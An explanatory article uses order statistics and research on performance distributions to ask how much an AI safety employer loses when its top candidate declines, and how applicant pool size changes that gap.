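# How large is the gap between the first and second choice for AI safety jobs?

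## What is the gap between first and second choice, and why does it matter?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and other serious harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, test models for dangerous abilities, and work out what rules governments might set. The field is small. In 2025, perhaps 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations devoted to it, and more worked on it in universities and elsewhere.

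AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire for their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research also hire for safety work, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Fellowships are short paid programmes that pair newcomers with an experienced researcher. One of them, MATS, has mentors from all six of these organisations and took 446 fellows in the four years before its summer 2026 round.

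Many of these openings draw hundreds of applications, yet employers say they struggle to hire. In *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* (2025), an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice to people who want their work to do good, said both sides were puzzled. Job seekers asked how there could be a shortage when every rejection email mentioned hundreds of applicants. Employers said these job seekers weren't applying to them and asked where they were.

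### One vacancy, two views

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit of fifteen people advertises for one researcher to test whether AI models will deceive the people supervising them, and 300 people apply. The staff read the applications, give the better applicants a trial task, interview a few, and offer the job to the woman they rank first. She turns it down for a job at an AI company. How much has the nonprofit lost?

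On one view, an employer loses little when its first choice turns down a job, because among 300 applicants somebody must be close behind her. She would also have added little by accepting, since the runner-up would have done nearly the same work. One participant in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a February 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further and argued that if only a tenth as many people applied for such roles, the best of them would be about as good as the best applicants now. Another wrote that an employer with 300 good applicants can afford to be extremely picky, and took that pickiness as a sign that good applicants are plentiful.

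The opposite view is that the best candidate is often far better than everyone else, so the other 299 applications don't help the nonprofit much. It may prefer to leave the job unfilled rather than hire its second choice.

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds*, from August 2019, describes a disagreement about whether more applicants are useful when many people have already applied. Some of its readers felt there was no point in applying for such jobs. 80,000 Hours itself and many of the organisations it helped with hiring thought that the best applicant was often much better than the next, so it was worth hearing about more people even when the pool was already large. It acknowledged that employers might be mistaken about their runners-up. It explored the question with a spreadsheet simulation and asked readers for real data on job performance.

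The statistician Francis Galton studied the underlying statistical problem in 1902, when he asked how to divide prize money between first and second place in a competition. His method required the average gaps between first, second and third place for a given number of competitors. Statisticians had previously drawn populations as smooth curves. Karl Pearson, also a statistician, wrote in *Life of Francis Galton* that he knew of nobody before Galton who had treated a population as a row of separate individuals with measurable gaps between neighbours.

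### The terms

The applicant pool is everyone who applies for a given role or programme, here 300 people, and it leaves out many who could do the job. Galton noticed that people stay out of competitions they expect to lose, and Pearson added that the first two horses in the Derby are the best of a far larger number of potential runners. Some people who could get the job also don't apply. The 80,000 Hours adviser said that most of their recent job offers were for posts they had not planned to apply for until a hiring manager wrote to them.

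A contender is an applicant whom the employer would seriously consider hiring. The 300 applicants might include 100 people with excellent degrees but only a dozen contenders. In the *80,000 Hours says we need more people* discussion, the manager of the 80,000 Hours job board wrote that applicants with great credentials often lack the particular skills or familiarity with the field that a role requires.

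Quality is how much a person would achieve in the role if hired. It depends on both the person and the role, so a brilliant mathematician may have low quality for a job that is mostly managing people. Employers can't observe quality when they choose whom to hire, so they estimate it from a CV, a trial task and a few interviews.

The top gap is the difference in quality between the best and second-best candidates in a pool. Suppose we could observe quality and measured it by the number of useful projects a candidate would finish in two years. If five applicants would finish 5, 8, 2, 6 and 4 projects, the sorted values, which statisticians call the order statistics of the sample, are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The two largest are 8 and 6, so the top gap is 2 projects.

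Whether a gap of 2 projects is large depends on how much people vary. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely values spread around their average. The five people average 5 projects, and their distances from that average are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3. The squares of those distances are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4. The SD is the square root of 4, or 2, so the top gap is one SD.

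Measuring the gap in standard deviations (SDs) makes it possible to compare a programming job with a policy job, even though their output isn't counted in the same units. But it doesn't show how much output an employer loses when it misses its first choice. A gap of one SD is a small loss if an SD is a tenth of an average employee's output, but it is equivalent to losing an average hire if an SD is as large as an average employee's whole output.

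A different group of five applicants would have a different gap between first and second choice. The gap given for a pool size is an average over many pools of that size, and the gap in any single hiring round may be much larger or smaller.

When an employer fills several places at once, the gap that matters is the cutoff gap, the difference in quality between the last person accepted and the first person rejected. If the nonprofit took two of the five applicants, the last person accepted would finish 6 projects and the first person rejected would finish 5, so the cutoff gap would be 1. The cutoff gap can be far smaller than the top gap, because people in the middle of a ranking are closer together than people at the ends. For 100 people whose values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Pearson put the gap between the 50th and the 51st at a tenth of the gap between the 1st and the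 2nd. He thought this explained why competitive examinations so often produce a wide gap in marks at the top of the list and hardly any halfway down.

The gap an employer reports can depend on how many people it is hiring. One organisation that was hiring ten people at once told 80,000 Hours that it had plenty of similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. An employer filling one vacancy from the same pool could have had a clear favourite.

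The hiring bar is the lowest expected quality at which an employer prefers hiring someone to leaving the role empty. It is above zero because every hire costs a salary and takes up a supervisor's time. Suppose the woman who declined in the pool of 300 would have finished 15 projects and the runner-up 12. If the hiring bar is 8, the runner-up gets the job and the nonprofit loses the top gap of 3 projects. If the bar is 13, the job stays empty and the nonprofit loses the equivalent of 2 projects, because it keeps money and time that it values as highly as 13 projects. Organisations have told 80,000 Hours that they sometimes leave a position unfilled after losing a top candidate.

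Replaceability is the extent to which an employer could fill a role equally well if the person offered it declined. 80,000 Hours emphasised the idea in its early years, using the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon seems to save 100 people, but another surgeon would probably have taken the post otherwise and saved many of them. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours stood by the argument but rejected a conclusion people had drawn from it, that anyone who takes a sought-after job at a good organisation achieves next to nothing. The argument shows that a person's real contribution is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller.

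In an invented example, if the replacement would have saved 90 of the 100 patients, the surgeon saves 10 extra lives. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the hospital finds no replacement, the surgeon saves an average of 28 extra lives (80% × 10 + 20% × 100), although the two surgeons are exactly as skilled as before. 80,000 Hours also noted that the replacement who misses out on the post is free to do good elsewhere. The 2015 article ended with an apology because its author feared that the simple version of the argument had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

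### Three measures of the gap

The gap between first and second choice can mean the difference in their output, the ratio of their output, or the difference in their scores. Two people who agree on every fact of a hiring round can still disagree about the size of the gap if one means the difference in output and the other means the ratio. An employer who has just finished interviewing may mean the gap in scores, which is the only one of the three that anyone has observed. The invented figures below compare the round with 300 applicants to a smaller round for the same job.

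| | 30 applicants | 300 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the best candidate would finish | 6 | 15 |
| Projects the runner-up would finish | 4 | 12 |
| Gap in absolute output | 2 | 3 |
| Ratio of first to second | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Interview scores out of 100 | 81 and 72 | 93 and 92 |
| Gap in interview scores | 9 | 1 |

With the larger pool, the ratio between the first and second choice shrinks from 1.5 to 1.25, so the runner-up is a closer substitute and would do 80 per cent of what the best candidate would, up from 67 per cent in the smaller pool. But the absolute gap grows from 2 projects to 3, so losing the first choice means losing more work.

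For an employer who wants work done, the absolute gap is what matters. A second choice who is "80 per cent as good" would finish 3 fewer projects, which is half of what the best of the 30 would have finished. The ratio is also meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as a count of projects. Interview marks have no true zero, so a candidate with 90 marks is not one and a half times as good as a candidate with 60.

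The difference between the scores in the table narrows from 9 points to 1 while the absolute gap widens. That can happen when scores bunch up near the top of the scale, where an interviewer can't record that one excellent candidate is much better than another. A nine-point lead might also appear between two equally good candidates, because one slept well or happens to share the interviewer's interests.

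### Who needs the answer

A candidate with an offer needs to know how far ahead of the runner-up she is to judge what she would add by accepting. She may do more good in a less crowded job if she is barely ahead of someone who would gladly say yes, but the organisation loses a lot if she is far ahead and declines. People deciding whether to apply at all face a vaguer version of the same question, with less information. In the *80,000 Hours says we need more people* discussion, someone with small children, a demanding job and no elite degree wrote that there would be no point in applying if organisations could meet all their needs with recent graduates of top colleges, and wanted to be told if that was the case.

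An employer needs to know how large the gap is between its first and second choice to decide how long to search. If 300 applicants each spend four hours applying, that is 1,200 hours in total, well over half a working year, compared with 120 hours for 30 applicants. The employer also spends time assessing candidates; 80,000 Hours, for example, tries people out for days before hiring them.

The top gap helps to determine whether extra applications are worthwhile. If one of the 300 applicants dropped out at random, the employer would lose nothing in 299 cases out of 300, because the best candidate would still be there. In the remaining case, the employer would hire the runner-up and lose the top gap. So if late applicants are as good as early ones and the employer can tell who is best, the last applicant to join a pool adds, on average, the top gap divided by the number of applicants. With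 a top gap of 3 projects and 300 applicants, that is a hundredth of a project.

A funder has to choose between paying for recruitment and paying for training. Anthropic's Residency, for which applications closed in November 2026, was an example of recruitment with some training. It sought professors, technical founders and senior engineers from other fields for six weeks to six months, at pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows 12 weeks of training with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and a research manager.

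If one outstanding person would achieve far more than the next best, a funder can do a lot of good by paying to find and persuade her. If the contenders are similarly good but few, training more of them looks better. If they are similarly good and plentiful, neither recruiting nor training will do much good, and the funder should pay for more jobs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that "hyper-selective" hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field. A funder would still need to know how far those candidates fall short of the people who got the jobs.

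## Does the gap shrink or grow as more people apply?

The gap can shrink or grow as more people apply, depending on how quickly outstanding people become rarer as the standard rises. A larger pool has more people near the top, which tends to bring the runner-up closer to the best candidate. But the best candidate is also further out in the tail of the distribution, where people are sparser, and this widens the gap.

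### The expected top gap

Suppose n people apply, and each person's quality is an independent random draw from the same population. Let F(x) be the share of that population whose quality is below x. For example, if quality is the number of projects a person would finish, F(10) = 0.98 means that 98% of the population would finish fewer than 10.

Now pick any level of quality x. It lies between the best and second-best candidates if exactly one applicant is above x and the other n − 1 are below it. A given applicant is above x with probability 1 − F(x), and the rest are all below it with probability F(x)^(n−1). Any of the n applicants could be the one above, so the probability is n × F(x)^(n−1) × [1 − F(x)]. Adding this up over every level of x gives the average width of the gap:

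expected top gap = n ∫ F(x)^(n−1) [1 − F(x)] dx

Nearly the same argument gives the value of one more applicant. When the nth person applies, she lifts the best quality in the pool past level x if she is above x and the n − 1 earlier applicants are all below it. The probability of that is F(x)^(n−1) × [1 − F(x)], which is the expression above without the n in front. So:

expected top gap = n × (expected best of n − expected best of n − 1)

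This is the earlier rule for the value of the last applicant, who has a 1/n chance of being the best and adds the top gap if she is. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.539 SDs above the mean, and the best of nine averages 1.485. The tenth applicant therefore adds 0.054 SDs on average, and multiplying that by ten gives a top gap of 0.54 SDs. The second-best of ten averages 1.001 SDs above the mean, which is also 0.54 SDs below the best.

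If the runner-up has quality s, the best candidate is a random draw from the people in the population whose quality is above s. The expected gap between the two is therefore the average amount by which those people exceed s. A larger pool has a better runner-up, so as the pool grows, the gap shrinks if this average is smaller at higher values of s and grows if it is larger.

### Normal distributions and ceilings

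On a bell curve, people above a high mark exceed it by less, on average, as the mark rises. Those more than 1 SD above the mean exceed that mark by an average of 0.53 SDs. The average excess falls to 0.37 SDs for those more than 2 SDs above the mean and 0.28 for those more than 3 SDs above. The gap between the first and second choice also shrinks as more people apply, from 0.54 SDs with 10 applicants to 0.36 with 100 and 0.29 with 1,000.

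Pearson calculated a gap of 0.360 SDs between first and second place among 100 competitors. Galton's quicker method, which cut the bell curve into 100 slices of equal area and put one competitor in the middle of each, gave 0.406. The exact figures have no simple formula, but Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* gives an integral that a computer can evaluate to find the average quality at any place in the ranking.

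The gap shrinks slowly as more people apply. With 300 applicants it is about 0.32 SDs, a ninth less than with 100. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) finds a similarly slow decline in the markups firms charge. In its model, customers' tastes vary randomly, and each customer buys from the firm she likes most. A firm can charge a markup of roughly the difference between how much its customers like it and how much they like their second choice, so markups shrink as that gap does. With normally distributed tastes, going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves the markup. With a million firms, the markup is still about a third of what it is with ten.

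So having 300 applicants doesn't guarantee a close second choice, even if ability follows a bell curve, which favours a small gap. A gap of 0.32 SDs may matter a little or a lot in practice. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) estimated that chief executives differ very little in talent, but that these small differences could justify large differences in pay because better executives run bigger companies.

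The best of 300 normal draws averages 2.88 SDs above the mean, and the best of 30 averages 2.04. So if nine in ten of 300 applicants dropped out at random, the best one left would be more than 0.8 SDs worse on average, over twice the drop from first choice to second. The forum participant could still be right that the best of a tenth as many applicants would be about as good, if the people who stopped applying were mostly the weaker ones.

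The gap shrinks much faster when quality has a maximum. If quality is uniform, meaning every level between a minimum and a maximum is equally common, the expected gap between the top two of n applicants is the range divided by n + 1. That is an eleventh of the range with 10 applicants and about a thousandth with 1,000. Quality might have a maximum in a job that consists of following a procedure correctly, since nobody can do better than making no mistakes.

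### The exponential dividing line

In an exponential distribution, the number of people falls by the same proportion with each equal step up in quality. If half of the people who can finish 5 projects can also finish 7, then half of those who can finish 7 can also finish 9. However good the runner-up is, people above her exceed her by one SD on average. The expected gap between the first and second choice is therefore one SD whether 10, 100 or 1,000 people apply.

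The gap in a single hiring round can be far from this average. *A Spacing Estimator* (Kreider, 2026) shows that each gap between neighbours in an exponential sample has a standard deviation equal to its mean. The gap between the top two candidates follows an exponential distribution, so it is under a tenth of its average in about one round in ten and over twice its average in about one in seven. An employer who has run three or four rounds has learned very little about the average gap.

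The average gap shrinks further down the ranking. Between second and third it is half the average top gap, between third and fourth it is a third, and so on. *The location of the largest exponential spacing and Euler's generalized pentagonal numbers* (2026) shows that, as the pool grows, the probability that the widest gap falls at a given rank, counted from the best candidate, approaches a fixed value. In a large pool, the widest gap is between first and second only about 52% of the time, so it is quite ordinary for an employer to find three excellent candidates and then a sharp drop.

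Gabaix and colleagues show that, in large pools, the expected top gap shrinks as more people apply if the distribution's upper tail thins out faster than an exponential's. The gap grows if the tail thins out more slowly.

### Pareto and lognormal distributions

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of heavy tails. In it, the share of people above level x is proportional to 1/x^α, where α is the tail exponent. A lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 3, doubling the standard cuts the number of people who meet it to an eighth, however high the standard already was.

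Because of this, the people above the runner-up look like a scaled-up copy of the whole population. If the runner-up would produce s, the best candidate would produce s × α/(α − 1) on average, provided α is above 1. So the runner-up's average output is (1 − 1/α) of the best candidate's, for any pool of two or more. That is two-thirds with α = 3 and half with α = 2. Since the best candidate's average output rises as more people apply and the runner-up's stays a fixed fraction of it, the absolute gap grows. With α = 3, ten times as many applicants makes the gap slightly more than twice as wide.

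These are ratios of averages, and a few pools with an extraordinary winner pull them down. In the median pool with α = 3, the runner-up would do 79% as much as the best candidate.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply, so that a researcher who is somewhat better at choosing problems, writing code and explaining results is far more productive. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, measures how unequal people's output is. Someone at the 90th percentile produces 1.7 times as much as someone at the 10th if σ = 0.2, 2.8 times as much if σ = 0.4, and 13 times as much if σ = 1.

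The table gives the expected top gap for each distribution, calculated from the formula above. The lognormal and Pareto rows use the output of the median person in the population as the unit. The percentages give the runner-up's average output as a share of the best candidate's. The normal row has no percentages because a scale in SDs from the mean has no true zero.

| Distribution of quality | Unit | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
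|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | SD | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Exponential | SD | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (81%) | 1.00 (87%) |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.2 | median output | 0.14 (90%) | 0.12 (93%) | 0.11 (94%) |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.4 | median output | 0.39 (80%) | 0.39 (86%) | 0.42 (89%) |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | median output | 2.6 (54%) | 4.6 (66%) | 7.6 (72%) |
| Pareto, α = 3 | median output | 0.78 (67%) | 1.7 (67%) | 3.6 (67%) |

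In the lognormal rows, the percentage gap between the first choice and the runner-up always shrinks as the pool grows. The absolute gap falls when σ is 0.2, barely changes when it is 0.4, and nearly triples when it is 1. With σ = 1 and 1,000 applicants, the runner-up would do 72% as much work as the first choice, but the difference is still as much work as seven or eight median people would do. The invented rounds of 30 and 300 applicants in the previous section had the same pattern.

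Gabaix and colleagues list the lognormal among the distributions whose top gap eventually grows without limit. The gap starts to widen only once the best candidate is far enough out in the tail, and a smaller σ puts that point further out. For σ = 0.2, that would take a pool of hundreds of thousands of people, which is why the figures for σ = 0.2 are still falling. For any job with a few thousand applicants or fewer, the size of σ matters more than whether the distribution is technically heavy-tailed.

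### The 80,000 Hours simulation

80,000 Hours reached much the same result in 2019 with a spreadsheet simulation instead of the formulas. The simulation generated random applicant pools of different sizes and recorded the best and second-best applicants in each. It first drew applicant quality from a normal distribution, then used the same numbers as exponents to produce a lognormal distribution.

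When applicant quality was normally distributed, the gap between the top two fell quickly at first and then seemed to level out at around 0.3 SDs. It does keep falling, but it would take about a million applicants to bring it down to 0.2 SDs. He concluded that losing the best applicant would usually be only a modest setback. When quality was lognormally distributed, the gap widened as more people applied, so the top applicant became harder to replace. He called this the model's most surprising result.

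He then varied σ and found that at 0.4 the gap stayed constant as the pool grew. The exact calculation closely matches this result, with the gap at that value changing by less than a tenth between 10 applicants and 1,000. When he made the distribution much more unequal, the gap eventually grew almost in proportion to the number of applicants.

Whether job seekers or employers are right depends on the job's σ. More applicants bring the runner-up closer to the first choice, as job seekers say, if σ is well below 0.4, but make the employer's favourite harder to replace, as employers say, if it is well above 0.4. The author was very unsure which applied to the jobs his readers wanted, and finding out requires evidence about real work.

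One of his claims needs a more extreme distribution than the others. He wrote that if a minority of people are much better than the rest, the 1,000th applicant could be almost as useful as the 100th. An applicant's value is the top gap divided by the size of the pool, so even a growing gap doesn't guarantee this:

| Distribution of quality | Value of the 100th applicant | Value of the 1,000th applicant |
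|---|---|---|
| Normal (in SDs) | 0.0036 | 0.0003 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 (in median output) | 0.046 | 0.0076 |

The 1,000th applicant adds about a twelfth as much as the 100th in the normal case and a sixth as much with σ = 1. Neither is close to "almost as useful". Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, the 1,000th applicant would add about 80% as much as the 100th, but the best candidate's average output would be 11 times the runner-up's. The gap between first and second choice can therefore grow even as each further applicant adds much less, and an employer who would hate to lose its favourite may still be right to stop advertising.

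A larger pool also lowers each applicant's chance of being the best, whether the gap between the top two is growing or shrinking. 80,000 Hours noted that with 100 normally distributed applicants, someone has to be about 2 standard deviations above the average to have a 10% chance of being the best. The same person would have an 81% chance of being the best of ten. The shape of the distribution changes how much the employer gains if that person is the best.

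### Hiring several people at once

For an employer with several places, the cutoff gap has a simpler formula. Let f(c) be the density of the population at the cutoff c, which is the share of people per unit of quality near that point. An employer with n applicants then has about n × f(c) of them per unit of quality there, so the distance from one to the next is about:

cutoff gap ≈ 1 / (n × f(c))

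Suppose a fellowship takes 50 of 1,000 applicants, whose quality follows a bell curve. The cutoff is 1.64 SDs above the mean, where the density is 0.103 per SD. The gap between the last person accepted and the first person rejected is therefore about 1/(1,000 × 0.103), or 0.01 SDs, which is practically nothing. The gap between the best applicant and the second-best is roughly 30 times as large.

If applications and fellowship places both double, the cutoff stays where it was and the gap halves. *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* (2017) proves that, for n uniform draws, gaps around a middle-ranked person shrink in proportion to 1/n. It also shows that neighbouring gaps there behave like independent exponential draws, so the cutoff gap in a single year can easily be double its average or close to zero. If applications double but the fellowship keeps to 50 places, the cutoff moves up to a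 sparser part of the curve, and the gap falls only from about 0.0097 to 0.0086 SDs.

Kreider tested an estimate of this kind against simulations of up to 250 draws. It was accurate for people near the middle of the ranking but could be off by as much as 20% in the tails. It is therefore more reliable for the cutoff in a large fellowship round than for the top gap. For example, with 100 normal draws, placing the "cutoff" where one person in 100 is better gives a top gap of 0.38 SDs, while the true figure is 0.36.

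The formula also explains why the organisation that was hiring ten people at once found it hard to choose between applicants. In the lognormal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. The formula gives the same ratio, with gaps of 0.38 and 7.6 times the median person's output when σ = 1 and there are 1,000 applicants. On a bell curve, the ratio would be about an eighth.

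The organisation would therefore have found its choice difficult under either distribution, and its experience is no evidence that quality follows a bell curve.

The gap also shrinks when an employer hires one person at a time from a pool that doesn't refill. With 100 applicants drawn from a normal distribution, the first choice is on average 0.36 SDs ahead of the second. Once the first choice is hired, the second is only 0.20 SDs ahead of the third. 80,000 Hours made this point about organisations that hire faster than their pool of plausible applicants grows, which take the best people first and leave smaller differences among those who remain.

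### When applicants don't come from one population

All these results assume that applicants are independent draws from a single population, which real applicants are not. The simplest example is when a pool is padded with people who have no chance of getting the job.

Suppose that 12 of 300 applicants are contenders and the other 288 would all be worse than any of the 12. The best and second-best applicants are then the same two people whether or not the 288 apply, and the gap between them would stay the same if another 2,700 applicants like the 288 applied. In the formula, each applicant contributes a factor for the probability that her quality is below x. For someone who could never reach the contenders' level, that factor is 1 at that level, so it doesn't affect the result.

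So the calculation should use a pool of 12. If the quality of the 12 contenders follows its own bell curve, the expected gap between the top two is 0.51 of the contenders' SD. Using all 300 applications would give 0.32 and make the first choice look too easy to replace. With a lognormal distribution and σ = 1, the gap for 12 contenders is about 2.7 times the median contender's output. Using 300 would give nearly 6 times and make the first choice look too hard to replace.

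The relevant spread is also that of the contenders, which may be much narrower or wider than that of all applicants. But if 300 applicants all come from one normal population, the top 12 are its upper end, not a separate bell curve, and the gap is 0.32 of the whole pool's SD.

People also choose whether to apply. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2000) returned to Galton's question about prizes and, like him, assumed that competitors' abilities are independent draws. They noted that this assumption is problematic in some models where people decide whether to enter. Someone who knows that a strong rival has applied may not apply, so one applicant's quality can affect who else is in the pool.

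80,000 Hours noted that applicants select themselves at both ends, since people who would be especially bad at a job don't consider it and overqualified people look for something more senior. Losing the weak applicants makes little difference to the top gap, for the same reason that adding more of them doesn't. Losing the strong ones can shrink it enormously. Suppose ability is normally distributed and everyone more than 2 SDs above the average looks for a better job. With 1,000 applicants from the rest, the top gap is about 0.02 SDs instead of 0.29, because many applicants are just below the cutoff. A job in the middle of a career ladder could therefore have a very small top gap even if people in the wider population differ hugely.

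Applicants may also resemble one another because they took the same course or saw the same advert. If this makes everyone in a pool better or worse by the same amount, the gap between the top two depends only on the differences that remain. If quality is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between applicants in a pool, that gap is 71% of what it would be for independent applicants with the same spread in quality across all pools.

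Finally, late applicants may be weaker or stronger than early ones. 80,000 Hours thought the best-suited people might apply first, leaving weaker candidates for an employer who extends the deadline. But it had often found that the best candidates needed strong encouragement to apply, either because they were busy or because they underestimated themselves.

An ordinary 100th applicant has a 1% chance of being the best in the pool. If the employer instead approaches someone from a group whose average is 1 SD higher, with the same spread, that person's chance is about 8%. An employer with hundreds of applicants can therefore have good reason to keep approaching particular people, even if more ordinary applications would be of little use.

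## How unequal are candidates in the work that AI safety employers hire for?

Extra applicants narrow the gap between the first and second choice if people's output varies modestly, and widen it if output varies a lot. For lognormal output, the threshold is a σ of about 0.4. An influential set of figures for ordinary jobs includes values above and below that threshold.

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) pooled studies of workers' output and grouped the jobs by how much information a worker has to process. The standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier, 32% in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook, and 48% in high-complexity jobs, such as physician. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt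 and Hunter, 1998) used the 48% figure for managerial and professional work, which would include most AI safety jobs.

The percentages describe applicants for these jobs, including those who weren't hired. If output is lognormal, they correspond to σ values of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.46. A larger pool would then narrow the gap between the top two applicants for mail carriers and cooks, and slightly widen it for physicians.

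### From standard deviations to output

Suppose 100 people apply for a professional job, and their output follows a bell curve with an SD of 48% of the average. The expected gap between the best and second-best applicants is 0.36 SDs, or about 17% of an average applicant's output (0.36 × 48%). The best would do about 2.2 times as much as the average applicant and the runner-up about 2.0 times as much, so the runner-up would do 92% as much as the best. Over a two-year contract, an employer that hires the runner-up instead of its first choice would lose about four months of an average applicant's work.

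With a lognormal distribution and the same SD, the gap is 46% of average output, or eleven months of work.

| Complexity of the job | SD, as a share of average output | Top gap among 100 applicants, normal | Top gap among 100 applicants, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 7% | 11% |
| Medium | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| High | 48% | 17% | 46% |

The gap depends more on the shape of the distribution than on the size of the pool. In the high-complexity row, going from 10 applicants to 1,000 shrinks the gap from 26% to 14% under a normal distribution and widens it from 43% to 52% under a lognormal one.

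Hunter and colleagues' work doesn't settle which column to use. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review written mainly for junior researchers in the effective altruism movement, Daniel and Todd (2021) complained that Hunter and colleagues seemed to assume bell curves without testing the tails. The psychologists dropped the bell curve for complex jobs only because it implied that some workers produce less than nothing (about one in 50, with an SD of 48%). A bell curve cut off at zero would avoid negative output without making anyone at the top more exceptional.

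### The dispute over heavy tails

In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis argued that psychologists had been wrong to assume that individual performance follows a bell curve. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they took the five journals with the highest impact factors in each of 54 fields and counted the articles each author published in them between January 2000 and June 2009.

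Of 25,006 authors in agriculture, 460 had ten or more articles, where a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would give about 35. Of 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy, 64 had more than ten nominations, where a bell curve would give five. A Pareto distribution fitted better than a bell curve in all 54 academic fields, all 42 groups of entertainers, and 31 of the 42 groups of politicians.

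Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the choice of measures and samples could produce this pattern by itself. They wanted a performance measure to reflect behaviour, combine many different behaviours, and cover a fixed period and comparable jobs. It should also include both weak and strong performers, record the full range of what they do, and not be distorted by people's motives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and simulations, they found that measures closer to this standard fitted a bell curve better.

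The journal counts fall well short of the standard because the sample includes only authors with at least one article. Marritt explains in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* that a sample from only the upper end of a bell curve looks highly skewed even though the whole population is normally distributed. A skewed sample of successful people is therefore poor evidence that the gap between the first and second choice grows as more people apply, since that gap would shrink if the whole population followed a bell curve.

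People can look more unequal in total output than in rate of output. Among NBA basketball players, career points have a long upper tail, but points per minute played don't. Good players get more minutes and longer careers, so career totals compound differences in skill with differences in opportunity. An employer offering everyone the same two-year contract should care more about the rate of output, unless its best hires would also get more staff and money.

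O'Boyle and Aguinis left out samples that relied only on supervisors' ratings, because companies often tell supervisors to grade on a curve or adjust the ratings afterwards. Ratings also have a maximum, which hides differences at the top, as with interview scores. The evidence for small gaps therefore comes partly from measures that understate differences, and the evidence for large gaps has the opposite problem.

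A Pareto distribution can fit better than a bell curve without being the best fit, so *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions in 229 samples. In 75% of the samples, the distribution that probably fit best was either an exponential or a power law with an exponential cutoff, which starts like a Pareto distribution but thins out faster at higher values. As the pool grows, the gap between the top two candidates stays the same under an exponential distribution, but under a power law with a cutoff it widens at first and then levels off.

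If that result holds, a larger pool won't close the gap, as job seekers might expect, or keep widening it, as employers might. But the 75% depends heavily on a tie-breaking rule. Before Joo and colleagues applied it, 58% of the samples had no clear best-fitting distribution. The rule favours distributions that can take fewer shapes, so the lognormal, which can take many, loses ties to the exponential.

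Publications in mathematics and in statistics, two fields close to the technical side of AI safety, were classified as lognormal without the tie-break. The tie-break was needed to classify publications in robotics as a power law with a cutoff, and four of the eight samples of bank tellers as normal.

More data of the same kind may not resolve this. Daniel and Todd describe a 2009 study by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman of 24 data sets that earlier researchers had said followed power laws. The statisticians could be confident for only one of them that no other heavy-tailed shape fitted about as well. Small differences in fit can also greatly change the results at the top. For the time authors spend on the New York Times bestseller list, two standard software packages gave tail exponents of 1.08 and 1.20. On the first estimate, the top 1% of authors would account for 71% of that time, and the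 runner-up's average would be 7% of the best author's. On the second, those figures would be 46% and 17%.

The size of the gap also varies widely among distributions called "heavy-tailed". Daniel and Todd estimate that the top 1% of workers in medium-complexity jobs such as cooking produce 3.7% of the output, assuming a bell curve. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write 4.0% of the papers, assuming a lognormal distribution. The top 1% of companies funded by Y Combinator, a startup investor, account for more than 80% of the total market value. The top scientists' share is much closer to the top cooks' share than to the top startups'.

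### Luck, credit and resources

An employer wants to know what a candidate would achieve in the job, but her record of papers, citations or pay also reflects luck and circumstances. If two researchers are equally able and one had a lucky paper, an employer that loses the lucky one to another job can expect the runner-up to do just as well, because both are equally likely to be lucky next time.

Daniel and Todd illustrate this with a lottery. Winnings are extremely unequal because a few people win enormous sums. But if every ticket has the same chance, each person's expected winnings depend only on how many tickets she bought. If most people bought between five and ten, most people have similar prospects. Research could work the same way if careers depend on a few unpredictable discoveries.

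The best evidence on how much luck matters comes from a study of 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years (Sinatra et al., 2016). In the study's model, a paper's citations equal the author's ability factor, which stays the same for her whole career, multiplied by a luck factor drawn afresh for each paper. The table gives the results as Daniel and Todd report them, with σ calculated from the shares.

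| | Share of total held by the top 1% | 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, per paper | 8.7% | 9.4 | 0.97 |
| Citations over a career | 7.2% | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| Papers written over a career | 4.0% | 3.8 | 0.57 |
| Ability factor | 3.1% | 2.9 | 0.46 |

Luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between individual papers in the logarithm of their citations. It mostly averages out over a career, but candidates for a junior research post may have written only two or three papers each, so differences in their citations mostly reflect luck.

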